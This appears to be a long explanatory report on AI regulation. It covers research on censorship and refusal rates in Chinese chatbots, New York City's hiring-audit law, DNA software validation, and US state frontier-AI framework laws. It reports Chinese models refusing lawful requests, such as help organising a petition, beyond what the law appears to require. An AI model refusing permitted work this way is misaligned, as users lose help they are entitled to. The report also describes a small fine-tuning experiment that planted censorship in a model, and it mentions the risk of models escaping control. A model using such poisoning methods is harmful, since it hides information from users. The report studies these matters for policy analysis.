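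Complying with a law can delay a product or reduce revenue even when the law forbids nothing. Apple may really need 18 months to build a safe intermediary, and a newspaper may really lose money without tracking cookies. Engineering plans and accounts can show whether such claims are true. If they are, lawmakers still have to decide whether the law's benefits justify the delay or lost revenue.

Apple's complaint about an "extreme interpretation" is a disagreement with the Commission over what Article 6(7) means, which the EU's courts could settle. By keeping Siri AI off European iPhones, Apple avoids the risk of a fine for launching it without equal access, but also makes it less likely that a court will ever decide whether the Commission's reading was right.

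## How much of what Chinese chatbots refuse to say does the law require?

Several AI developers in China must obey the same censorship rules, so researchers can compare different companies under one law. The Siri AI dispute allowed only a comparison of one company's products under different duties. If Chinese law required chatbots to refuse a question, every lawful Chinese chatbot would refuse it. The law therefore can't require more refusals than the least restrictive lawful chatbot makes. Any additional refusals by a rival must have another cause, such as the rival's own caution or an accident of training.

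This reasoning works only if the lenient chatbot is lawful and the companies had the same instructions at about the same time, and neither is easy to confirm in China.

### What do the rules fix?

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote Article 4, which requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it launches a public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, handles registration and can fine companies or shut them down. By its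 count, 238 services registered in 2024.

Article 4 limits what a chatbot may produce but does not specify how it should respond when a user raises a forbidden subject. The chatbot could refuse, change the subject, recite the official position or give a careful factual answer. A technical standard narrows these options. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, describes the assessment a company should submit when it registers.

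The company must write two banks of at least 500 test questions each. The first contains questions the model should refuse, covering 17 risks such as subversion, harm to the state's image and ethnic discrimination. The second contains questions it should not refuse, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The company then tests the model on at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the sample from the first bank and no more than 5% of the sample from the second.

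The standard therefore sets the passing scores, but the company writes the test questions. One developer might put "Who was Liu Xiaobo?", a question about the imprisoned Nobel laureate, in its bank of questions to refuse. Another might leave it out of both banks and let its model answer. Both could pass, but only the first developer's chatbot would refuse the question.

Refusing too much also breaks the standard. A chatbot must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content, but "all other questions shall be answered normally". A company that blocks a harmless question about Chinese history can't cite the standard as its reason. However, a model can pass the second test by reciting the official position, because that test measures only refusals. Under the standard, companies should also guide their models towards "positive" content.

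A newer national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the duty to answer all other questions in its main text, but puts the question banks and the 95% and 5% thresholds in an appendix marked "for reference". It lists DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud business and Baidu among its drafters. The list doesn't show how much influence each company had, but some of the developers that must meet the thresholds had a part in writing them.

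### Four Chinese models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four from China and five from the United States. They based the questions on Human Rights Watch reports, events the Chinese government had censored on social media, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages it had blocked. For most models, they asked every question in 100 separate conversations.

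When Pan and Xu asked their questions in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time.

Pan and Xu tested whether Chinese models refuse more often simply because they are less capable, or because their developers expect users to want something different. They looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that the government lets people discuss or on which it publicises its own view. The Chinese models refused these much less often, and the gap with the American models narrowed. If either explanation were right, the gap would probably have been similar on both kinds of question.

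Pan and Xu also compared the models' refusals in Chinese and English. If censored Chinese text in the training data caused the refusals, a model should refuse more often in Chinese. The models did, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This is weaker evidence than the 30 questions, because what a model learns in one language can affect its answers in another.

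These results suggest that Chinese law matters, though Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't establish cause. The differences among the Chinese models suggest that the law doesn't explain everything. ChatGLM's 10% refusal rate isn't a reliable upper limit on what the law required, because the version Pan and Xu tested came out before the Measures took effect. Ernie Bot is a safer comparison, since it and Baichuan's model both came out in 2023, after the Measures. If Ernie Bot complied with the law, the law can't have required refusals more than 32% of the time on these questions, so at least 28 percentage points of Baichuan's 60% refusal rate would have had another cause.

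That calculation covers only refusals, and a company may refuse less because it restricts answers in other ways. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with about 8% of Baichuan's. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which tested three Chinese chatbots on about 30 topics, likewise found that DeepSeek refused most often and most plainly, while Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen gave longer answers, some of them completely misleading. The law may require a company to keep certain facts from users, but the company seems to have considerable freedom in how it does so.

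Pan and Xu also accessed the models through APIs, and Chinese consumer apps can add further controls. Ernie Bot, for instance, erased the whole conversation after some questions. A low refusal rate in the study therefore doesn't prove that ordinary users met few restrictions.

The wording of the refusals doesn't help users work out who was responsible. ChatGLM apologised that "as an AI assistant I can only provide objective information", which makes a refusal that the law may have required look like a feature of the product. A developer that says "due to regulation" may be doing the reverse, by attributing its own choice to the law.

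### Restrictions in a model that anyone can download

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model designed to reason through problems before answering. It also published the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power could run a copy without using DeepSeek's service. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that the political restrictions remained in the downloaded copy.

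The researchers began with 96 sensitive topics, drawn mainly from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet. They collected questions on these topics from Reddit and Twitter and had an American model write more. Some questions about China are also requests for something dangerous, which most chatbots would refuse, so the researchers removed any that one of three American models flagged as unsafe. They kept only the questions that R1 censored, which left 10,030 in English.

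Naseh and colleagues put the same questions to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and counted only 13 clear refusals. Most concerned the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. Alibaba and DeepSeek are both Chinese companies and had both published their models' weights, so DeepSeek seems to have restricted its model far more than the law required.

The contrast is real but smaller than those numbers suggest. R1 censored all 10,030 questions because the researchers had discarded every question it answered. This removed any question that QwQ-32B would have refused but R1 answered, so the comparison could only make R1 look stricter. In a separate test, the researchers generated 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics without selecting them by R1's response, and R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics. This confirms that R1 was heavily restricted, but the researchers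 don't report the same test for QwQ-32B.

The comparison also counts different things for the two models. Only 2.7% of R1's censored replies were refusals. The other 97.3% were stock answers, such as a declaration that Taiwan has always been part of China in reply to a question about the history of its independence movement. R1 gave about 270 refusals, which is still about 20 times QwQ-32B's 13. Naseh and colleagues give no count of stock answers from QwQ-32B and say only that it showed no strong pattern of censorship.

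TC260's standard may help to explain why R1 often recited stock answers and rarely refused. A stock answer counts as an answer, avoids prohibited content and is "positive". DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that it trained R1 with this in mind, and the standard didn't require R1 to answer a historical question with a slogan.

### Does the law reach the weights?

Alibaba's QwQ-32B was much stricter on the company's official website than when downloaded. Alibaba seems to have put most of its restrictions in the service around the model, while DeepSeek also put them in the model itself. TC260's 2024 standard defines a generative AI service as one offered to the public within China. It doesn't mention a copy that a researcher runs in Massachusetts, which suggests DeepSeek could have published less restricted weights.

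In DeepSeek's defense, it may have had to train restrictions into the model it used in China. The standard applies to a model's direct output, before any other processing, and requires at least 90% of its answers to a set of test questions to be free of the listed risks. A company that relied entirely on a website filter might therefore fail. Publishing the same model for everyone else was still an implementation choice, though training a second version would have cost money.

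DeepSeek's other models support this view. Naseh and colleagues put the 10,030 questions to DeepSeek-V3, released a month before R1, and found censorship in about 13% of its replies. DeepSeek also published six smaller models trained on R1's output, and these censored no more than 0.3%. If the law required every published model to be as restricted as R1, publishing these seven models would have been illegal.

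Restricting the smaller models would have been easy. Naseh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan, and it then censored its answers to 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan. DeepSeek may never have considered whether its smaller models needed the restrictions, but it chose to publish them without any.

One result complicates the claim that R1's restrictions come with its weights. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects. The answers from DeepSeek's R1 differed clearly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but the answers from the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. How Amazon runs the model may have changed its behaviour. Anyone who blames DeepSeek or Chinese law for an answer therefore needs to know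 which version produced it.

### When the request is lawful

A more direct test is to ask for something the rules don't appear to forbid. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as organising a petition. They made three versions of each, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented country, changing only the place names and the word for the government. They tested the requests in English on four Chinese models: Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6.

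The models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set abroad and 29% of those set in an invented country. General caution would have produced similar refusal rates in all three settings. One model, Kimi, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused when the cities were Chinese.

Across all three settings, the Chinese models also refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government. A lawful rally for the government seems unlikely to incite subversion, so the standard's duty to answer all other questions should apply. Over-compliance is a plausible explanation for the refusals. Confusion between criticism and organising is a weak one, because three of the four models correctly labelled political criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests. Yet the Chinese models refused 42%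 of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone.

Chinese law doesn't bind American models in the same way, but they still refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad. So some of the Chinese models' extra caution about China may come from something other than the law, such as safety training that discourages helping users do things that could endanger them. Liu and colleagues say their experiment can't separate that explanation from legal caution or the influence of training data.

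Counting refusals can also hide restrictions. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' answers avoided the request without refusing it, for example by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. An auditor who counted only refusals would overestimate how open the models were in Chinese.

### Other explanations for the differences

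A model's age could explain some of the variation, since rules and enforcement changed between 2023 and 2026. It explains ChatGLM's low rate well, although Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also be responsible. It does not explain well the gap between Ernie Bot and Baichuan's model, or between R1 and the smaller models DeepSeek published with it.

Unpublished instructions are harder to rule out. The CAC may have told Baichuan to block subjects that it never raised with Baidu. Pan and Xu cite evidence that specialised CAC teams audited how models answered politically sensitive questions. They also quote an official account of an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025, according to which Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and other companies had improved their blocking of political content. That campaign came too late to explain Baichuan's refusals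 in 2023, and a regulator has reason to claim credit for companies' changes. Still, the campaign shows that officials deal with individual companies, so developers under the same published law may face different demands.

Private government instructions are a less convincing explanation for refusals when one company's models refuse at different rates. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help write material for influence campaigns. DeepSeek's V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of those critical of China, a drop of 78 percentage points. For DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the drop was 55 points. An official order to DeepSeek would probably have covered both models, so the difference more likely comes from how DeepSeek trained them, whether or not it intended the result.

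In the same benchmark, Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, blocked 55 of 200 requests critical of China with a filter outside the model. Someone had to install that filter, so it can't be an accident of training. But TC260's standard requires companies to screen what users type, using keywords or similar methods, and recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. A public service in China must therefore screen inputs, though much of the keyword list may be Moonshot's own work.

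Companies' question banks and keyword lists could settle many of these disputes. If a company had listed a question for refusal before any official complained about it, that would suggest the refusal was the company's choice, while a dated order from the CAC would suggest the government required it. Under the 2024 standard, companies send their assessment reports to the regulator but don't have to publish them.

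### Bias that no developer chose

Training data could also make a chatbot favour the government without any instruction to its developer. In China the law is partly responsible for what that data leaves out, because TC260's standard prohibits companies from training models on information that the state has blocked. A Chinese model may therefore give a false answer about a dissident because its training data lacked the true one. Missing facts explain Kimi's refusal less well, since organising a petition takes much the same knowledge in Beijing as in Canada.

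Researchers can use American models to study the effect of training data without the legal duty. For *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of Chinese web text that developers can use for training. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share reached 24% among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions.

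OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether the companies' models had memorised phrases typical of Chinese state media. Given the first ten words, the models correctly completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. The researchers also trained an open model, Llama 2, on 6,400 additional articles scripted by the government. It then gave a more favourable answer about China than the original model almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese news or ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects, so the result doesn't come only from training on more Chinese text.

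Waight and colleagues then asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the answers, with both shown in the same language, without knowing which had been given to the Chinese-language question. They judged that answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time, as they would by chance.

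No Chinese rule required OpenAI to favour Beijing, and nothing suggests that it chose to. Waight and colleagues call the influence "indirect and unintentional". They can't prove that state media caused the bias in commercial models, because nobody outside the companies can retrain those models without that material. But the memorised phrases and the Llama experiment make it a likely cause.

State media in the training data can apparently make a model's answers more favourable to the government without making it refuse. GPT-4o refused none of Pan and Xu's questions, yet in the *Nature* study an AI judge rated its answers about China more favourable in Chinese than in English 84% of the time. Chinese chatbots might therefore have a favourable tone even without the 2023 Measures, but this training data does not explain their refusals.

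American developers could now try to correct the bias, but that may be difficult. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of the copied text. Removing state media would also leave much less to train on in some languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

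## Can an AI system pass a required audit without being properly checked?

China's 2024 standard fixed the scores a chatbot had to reach but let each company write its own test questions. By contrast, New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that screens job applicants, specifies what auditors must calculate but sets no minimum score. An employer can comply even if the published result is bad, and some employers can comply with a good result that reveals little about how they hire.

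### What does Local Law 144 require?

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars an employer from screening candidates for a job or promotion with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Enforcement began in July 2023. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

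An employer needs an audit only if the tool's output substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to employers that rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a résumé score 30% of the weight in its decision, and an interview and a writing test 35% each, needs no audit. If it uses the same software but gives the score 40% and the others 30% each, it needs one.

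For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the percentage of each group that the tool selected, then divides it by the highest percentage for any group to get the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The auditor must calculate these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

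Local Law 144 doesn't set that threshold or any other. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law doesn't require any particular action based on the audit's results. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and comply fully with Local Law 144, but still lose a discrimination case.

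The required calculation covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the tool's scores predict job performance, and may skip the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. A tool that decides whom to invite to apply needs no audit, because the law covers outside candidates only once they have applied for a specific job.

The impact ratio also depends on where the employer sets its cut-off. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants received a 5 more often than White applicants. But White applicants more often received at least a 4, and almost equal shares of each group received at least a 3. The sample was too small to measure these gaps precisely.

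Even a precise ratio wouldn't explain the gap, since one group of applicants may be better qualified. To rule out that explanation, Gaebler and colleagues changed only the names, pronouns and similar clues to race and gender in the applications. The eight models they tested generally gave moderately higher scores to women and to minority applicants. This is better evidence of how a model responds to race and gender, but Local Law 144 doesn't require such a test.

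For tools that give scores, the city's rule requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scored above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview, but the audit doesn't have to include this difference.

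### How can combining employers hide a disparity?

Vendors usually sell the same tool to many employers, and an auditor may combine those employers' data. The invented figures below show what can happen.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 (for women) |
| Employer B | 20 of 100 | 36 of 100 | 0.56 (for men) |
| Combined | 60 of 200 | 56 of 200 | 0.93 (for women) |

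Employer A selects men at twice the rate of women, while Employer B favours women almost as strongly. These disparities nearly cancel out in the combined data, where the selection rates are 30% for men and 28% for women. A woman who applied to A would read that the ratio of women's to men's selection rates was 0.93, although at A it was 0.50.

An employer may rely on a combined audit if it has never used the tool or if it gave the auditor data from its own use. Combining data helps new users, which have no data, and small employers, which may have too few applicants for a reliable ratio. But the rule also covers employers that don't need the help. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection gives the example of an employer with three years of data, which is enough for a sound audit of its own. That employer may still use a combined audit if it provides those data. The employers in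 a combined audit don't have to be hiring for the same type of job.

Employer A could therefore lawfully publish 0.93. It would have to state where the data came from, so a careful reader might learn that other employers had contributed, but it wouldn't have to publish its own ratio. Using the combined figure is an implementation choice, because the rule also allows A to use only its own data. If A told applicants that the law required the combined figure, it would be misattributing its own choice to the law. An investigator who suspected A of hiding the disparity would want to know whether A had seen its own ratio before choosing which one to publish.

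### What did the published audits contain?

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Readers often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained. Some employers' reports on tools from the vendor HireVue had many identical numbers, and the researchers thought these probably came from the same analyses. The rules may well allow reports to share analyses.

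About 16% of the reports used "test data", meaning data that didn't come from real use of the tool. The rules allow this when there isn't enough real data, but set no requirements for how to produce it. Some audits used scores from a random number generator, which have no connection with the tool, so those audits didn't check the tool itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that different ways of constructing test data can lead to very different results, and that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

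In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants. The city doesn't let auditors estimate this information, so they leave those applicants out of the calculations and report how many there were. The city's own sample audit shows how much this can affect the results. It lists 390 Black applicants, of whom the tool selected 170, and gives them an impact ratio of 0.84. It leaves out another 250 applicants whose sex or race was unknown. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool had rejected them all and 1.27 if it had selected them all.

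Neither extreme is likely, but Gerchick and colleagues used this method to find the range of possible ratios in the published audits. Under the worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

Some companies still drew sweeping conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the published version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants.

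These claims are audit washing, because the audits were too weak to support them. An employer that posts the same figures and explains what they leave out isn't audit washing, even if the figures are poor. Some news outlets also overstated what the audits showed, reporting when the law took effect that it made employers prove their software was free of racial and gender bias, though it has never required this.

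### Why does a missing audit prove so little?

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found nothing from most employers, and 18 audit reports and 13 notices in total. Only 267 of the employers were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, and they accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. The sample was mainly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

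These counts don't show that the other 95% of employers broke the law. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software, and outsiders can't check that decision. Where the students found no audit, the employer may not use such a tool, or may give the tool's score too little weight to need an audit. It may also have never heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, have withheld an audit it paid for, or have posted one somewhere the students didn't look.

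Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when the public can't tell whether an employer is complying. Researchers can count the employers that published an audit, but they can't calculate what share of employers broke the law, because they don't know how many needed an audit.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some may be right. One said it used these tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, which is a lawful way to avoid the audit. To test the others' claims, an investigator would need records of how recruiters used the scores. If recruiters kept rejecting people who had low scores but did well on everything else, the employer could hardly claim that the score was a minor factor.

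Employers also have a reason to keep an audit private, since a low impact ratio could help someone who sues for discrimination. In a companion study, several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also describe an employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer didn't answer their questions, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York. Wright and colleagues estimate the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, which a large company might prefer to the cost of a discrimination case.

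### How well did the city enforce the law?

In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

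The department relied mainly on complaints. A candidate can complain only if she suspects that an employer used such a tool, and even then her complaint may not reach the department. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

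The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to review audits more thoroughly, check whether employers renewed them each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

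Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's staff concluded that the department had that power but rarely used it. If the staff are right, the department chose to wait for complaints. It didn't blame the law for that choice, however, and its budget and staffing records could confirm its explanation about resources.

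Timko and Schmidt, writing for DCI Consulting, and the law firm DLA Piper both told employers in early 2026 to prepare for stricter enforcement. Both firms have something to gain from that advice, since DCI sells audits under Local Law 144 and DLA Piper advises employers on AI.

### How did DNA software meet its standard?

Forensic laboratories must test their DNA software before using it in real cases, and the standard for those tests is more ambitious than New York's hiring law. Probabilistic genotyping software estimates whether a particular person's DNA is in a sample, such as a swab from a gun that several people have handled. It produces a likelihood ratio, and a ratio of 1,000 means the DNA results would be 1,000 times more probable if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if an unknown person had. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said in March 2025 that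 laboratories had used it in more than 690,000 cases.

The standard, ASB 018, dates from 2020 and comes from a standards board set up by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences. It is meant to help each laboratory find out which kinds of sample its software handles reliably, so that it can limit the software's use. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard with five reports on STRmix, two from New York City's laboratory and one each from Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach, Florida. Wherever the standard was ambiguous, the researchers chose the reading most favourable to the laboratory. On that basis all five reports could count as compliant, but none set limits on the types of sample the laboratory would analyse.

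One gap is that the tests can leave out the analyst's mistakes. In a real case, the analyst has to estimate how many people's DNA is in the sample, and a wrong estimate can change the result. In New York's 2021 tests, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software missed some true contributors in samples like these. The Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories instead gave the software the correct number, which an analyst wouldn't have in a real case. ASB 018 allows this because it calls for laboratories to examine both accuracy and the analyst's estimates, but not to measure how the estimates affect accuracy.

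The standard is also weakly worded. A laboratory must "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, but doesn't have to decide in advance what would count as failure. In Maryland's tests, the software missed true contributors up to 16% of the time, and the laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected" without having stated what results it expected. New York's earlier report described false matches as "not a failure of STRmix". In all five reports, the accuracy tests used only samples from one person, which are among the easiest to analyse.

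It's not always clear who did the testing. According to a memo in Colorado's report, the software's developer submitted the summary and data files. The laboratory may have checked them carefully, but the standard doesn't prohibit a developer from doing some or all of the work.

The study shows what the standard could allow, though a strict assessor might demand more. The researchers found just five reports in a voluntary public collection, although 91 American laboratories reportedly use STRmix. Only Maryland claims that its report follows ASB 018, and three of the five predate the standard. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases involving this kind of software, so they know it well but also have a professional interest in how courts treat it.

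A laboratory's claim of compliance can influence a judge. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted a program's compliance with such standards in favour of admitting its results. Judges in the American employment cases similarly treated a grievance procedure as evidence of fair treatment. If a laboratory tested only fresh samples, then cited its compliance with ASB 018 to support a result from badly degraded DNA, that would be audit washing even if it had carried out every test honestly.

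### Is a weak audit better than none?

Even the flawed audits under Local Law 144 revealed possible discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues found only nine such ratios among 386. Part of the difference arises because each audit contains many ratios, and one low ratio is enough to include an audit in the 53%. Without the law, applicants and their lawyers would probably never have seen these figures.

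Laboratories' own tests have also helped defendants keep doubtful evidence out of court. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded DNA results because the samples fell outside the limits those tests had established.

Regulators can also start with a weak audit and strengthen it later. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection said it had set no requirements for test data so that "best practices" could develop. The provision on combined data is in the department's rule but not in the city council's law, so the department could probably tighten it without a new law.

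The DNA study gives a reason to doubt that improvement will follow on its own. Four of the five reports either predate ASB 018 or don't mention it, yet they could still pass. Jin and colleagues note that those laboratories wouldn't have had to change much to comply. A standard like this may give existing practice a new credential and reduce the pressure to improve it.

Stricter calculations could also lead employers to avoid audits. If the city made employer A publish its own ratio of 0.50, A would have a new reason to give the tool's score less weight, or to claim that it had. Giving the score less weight might help the women who apply to A, but only claiming to would leave them with the same tool and no audit. The city would need to see how A makes its hiring decisions to know which had happened.

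## What do AI laws leave for developers to decide?

New York City's hiring law sets out exactly what auditors must calculate, but laws on the most powerful AI models are much less specific. They mostly require a developer to publish a description of how it will judge and control its models' dangers, and then to follow it. A developer's claim that it complies may therefore mean only that it followed rules it wrote itself.

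### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

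California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it approaches ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside testers. The law sets no thresholds, names no tests and doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be before the developer has to withhold it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

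Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that gives a novice useful help with a biological weapon, and to have outside experts test for this. Another promises to withhold a model only if it could guide the novice through every step. It tests its models itself and allows an exception when a competitor has already released something similar. SB 53 doesn't rule out the second framework, so both developers comply if they follow the frameworks they published.

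The stricter developer also takes on more legal risk. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow "its own" framework. The stricter developer would therefore break the law if it skipped the outside experts, while the other developer could legally skip them because it never promised to use them.

SB 53 does set some specific duties. A developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and review its framework every year. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Because developers must publish their frameworks, outsiders can also compare the two and ask the second developer to defend its exception.

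New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As passed in June 2025, it would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the ban with a duty to publish a framework. It requires a description "in detail", which California's law doesn't. The state's financial regulator has broad power to make rules under the Act, so it could later narrow what developers decide.

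Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The comparison below draws on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and the texts of the laws.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
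| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who sets the risk thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer |

### What will the Illinois audits check?

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* calls for an "independent audit of compliance", in which the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the duties on frameworks and related disclosures. This wording is narrower than "independent third-party safety audits", the description in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

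An auditor could find that the second developer wrote, published and followed its lenient framework, and correctly report that it had complied. The auditor wouldn't have to decide whether the threshold was too high. The developer would be audit washing if it then advertised the report as proof that its models were safe.

The audits could still catch serious failures. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls. It also checks compliance with the ban on misleading statements about risk, so it could object if a framework described tests that never took place. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, can forbid it to copy documents or take notes, and publishes the report with redactions. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first,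 because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack experience with formal audits.

### Who decided that Anthropic had met its threshold?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that it had met a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages catastrophic risks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. It can have a model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or it can "observe or expect" capabilities improving at twice the baseline pace, with two years' progress in one. The second way also requires that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

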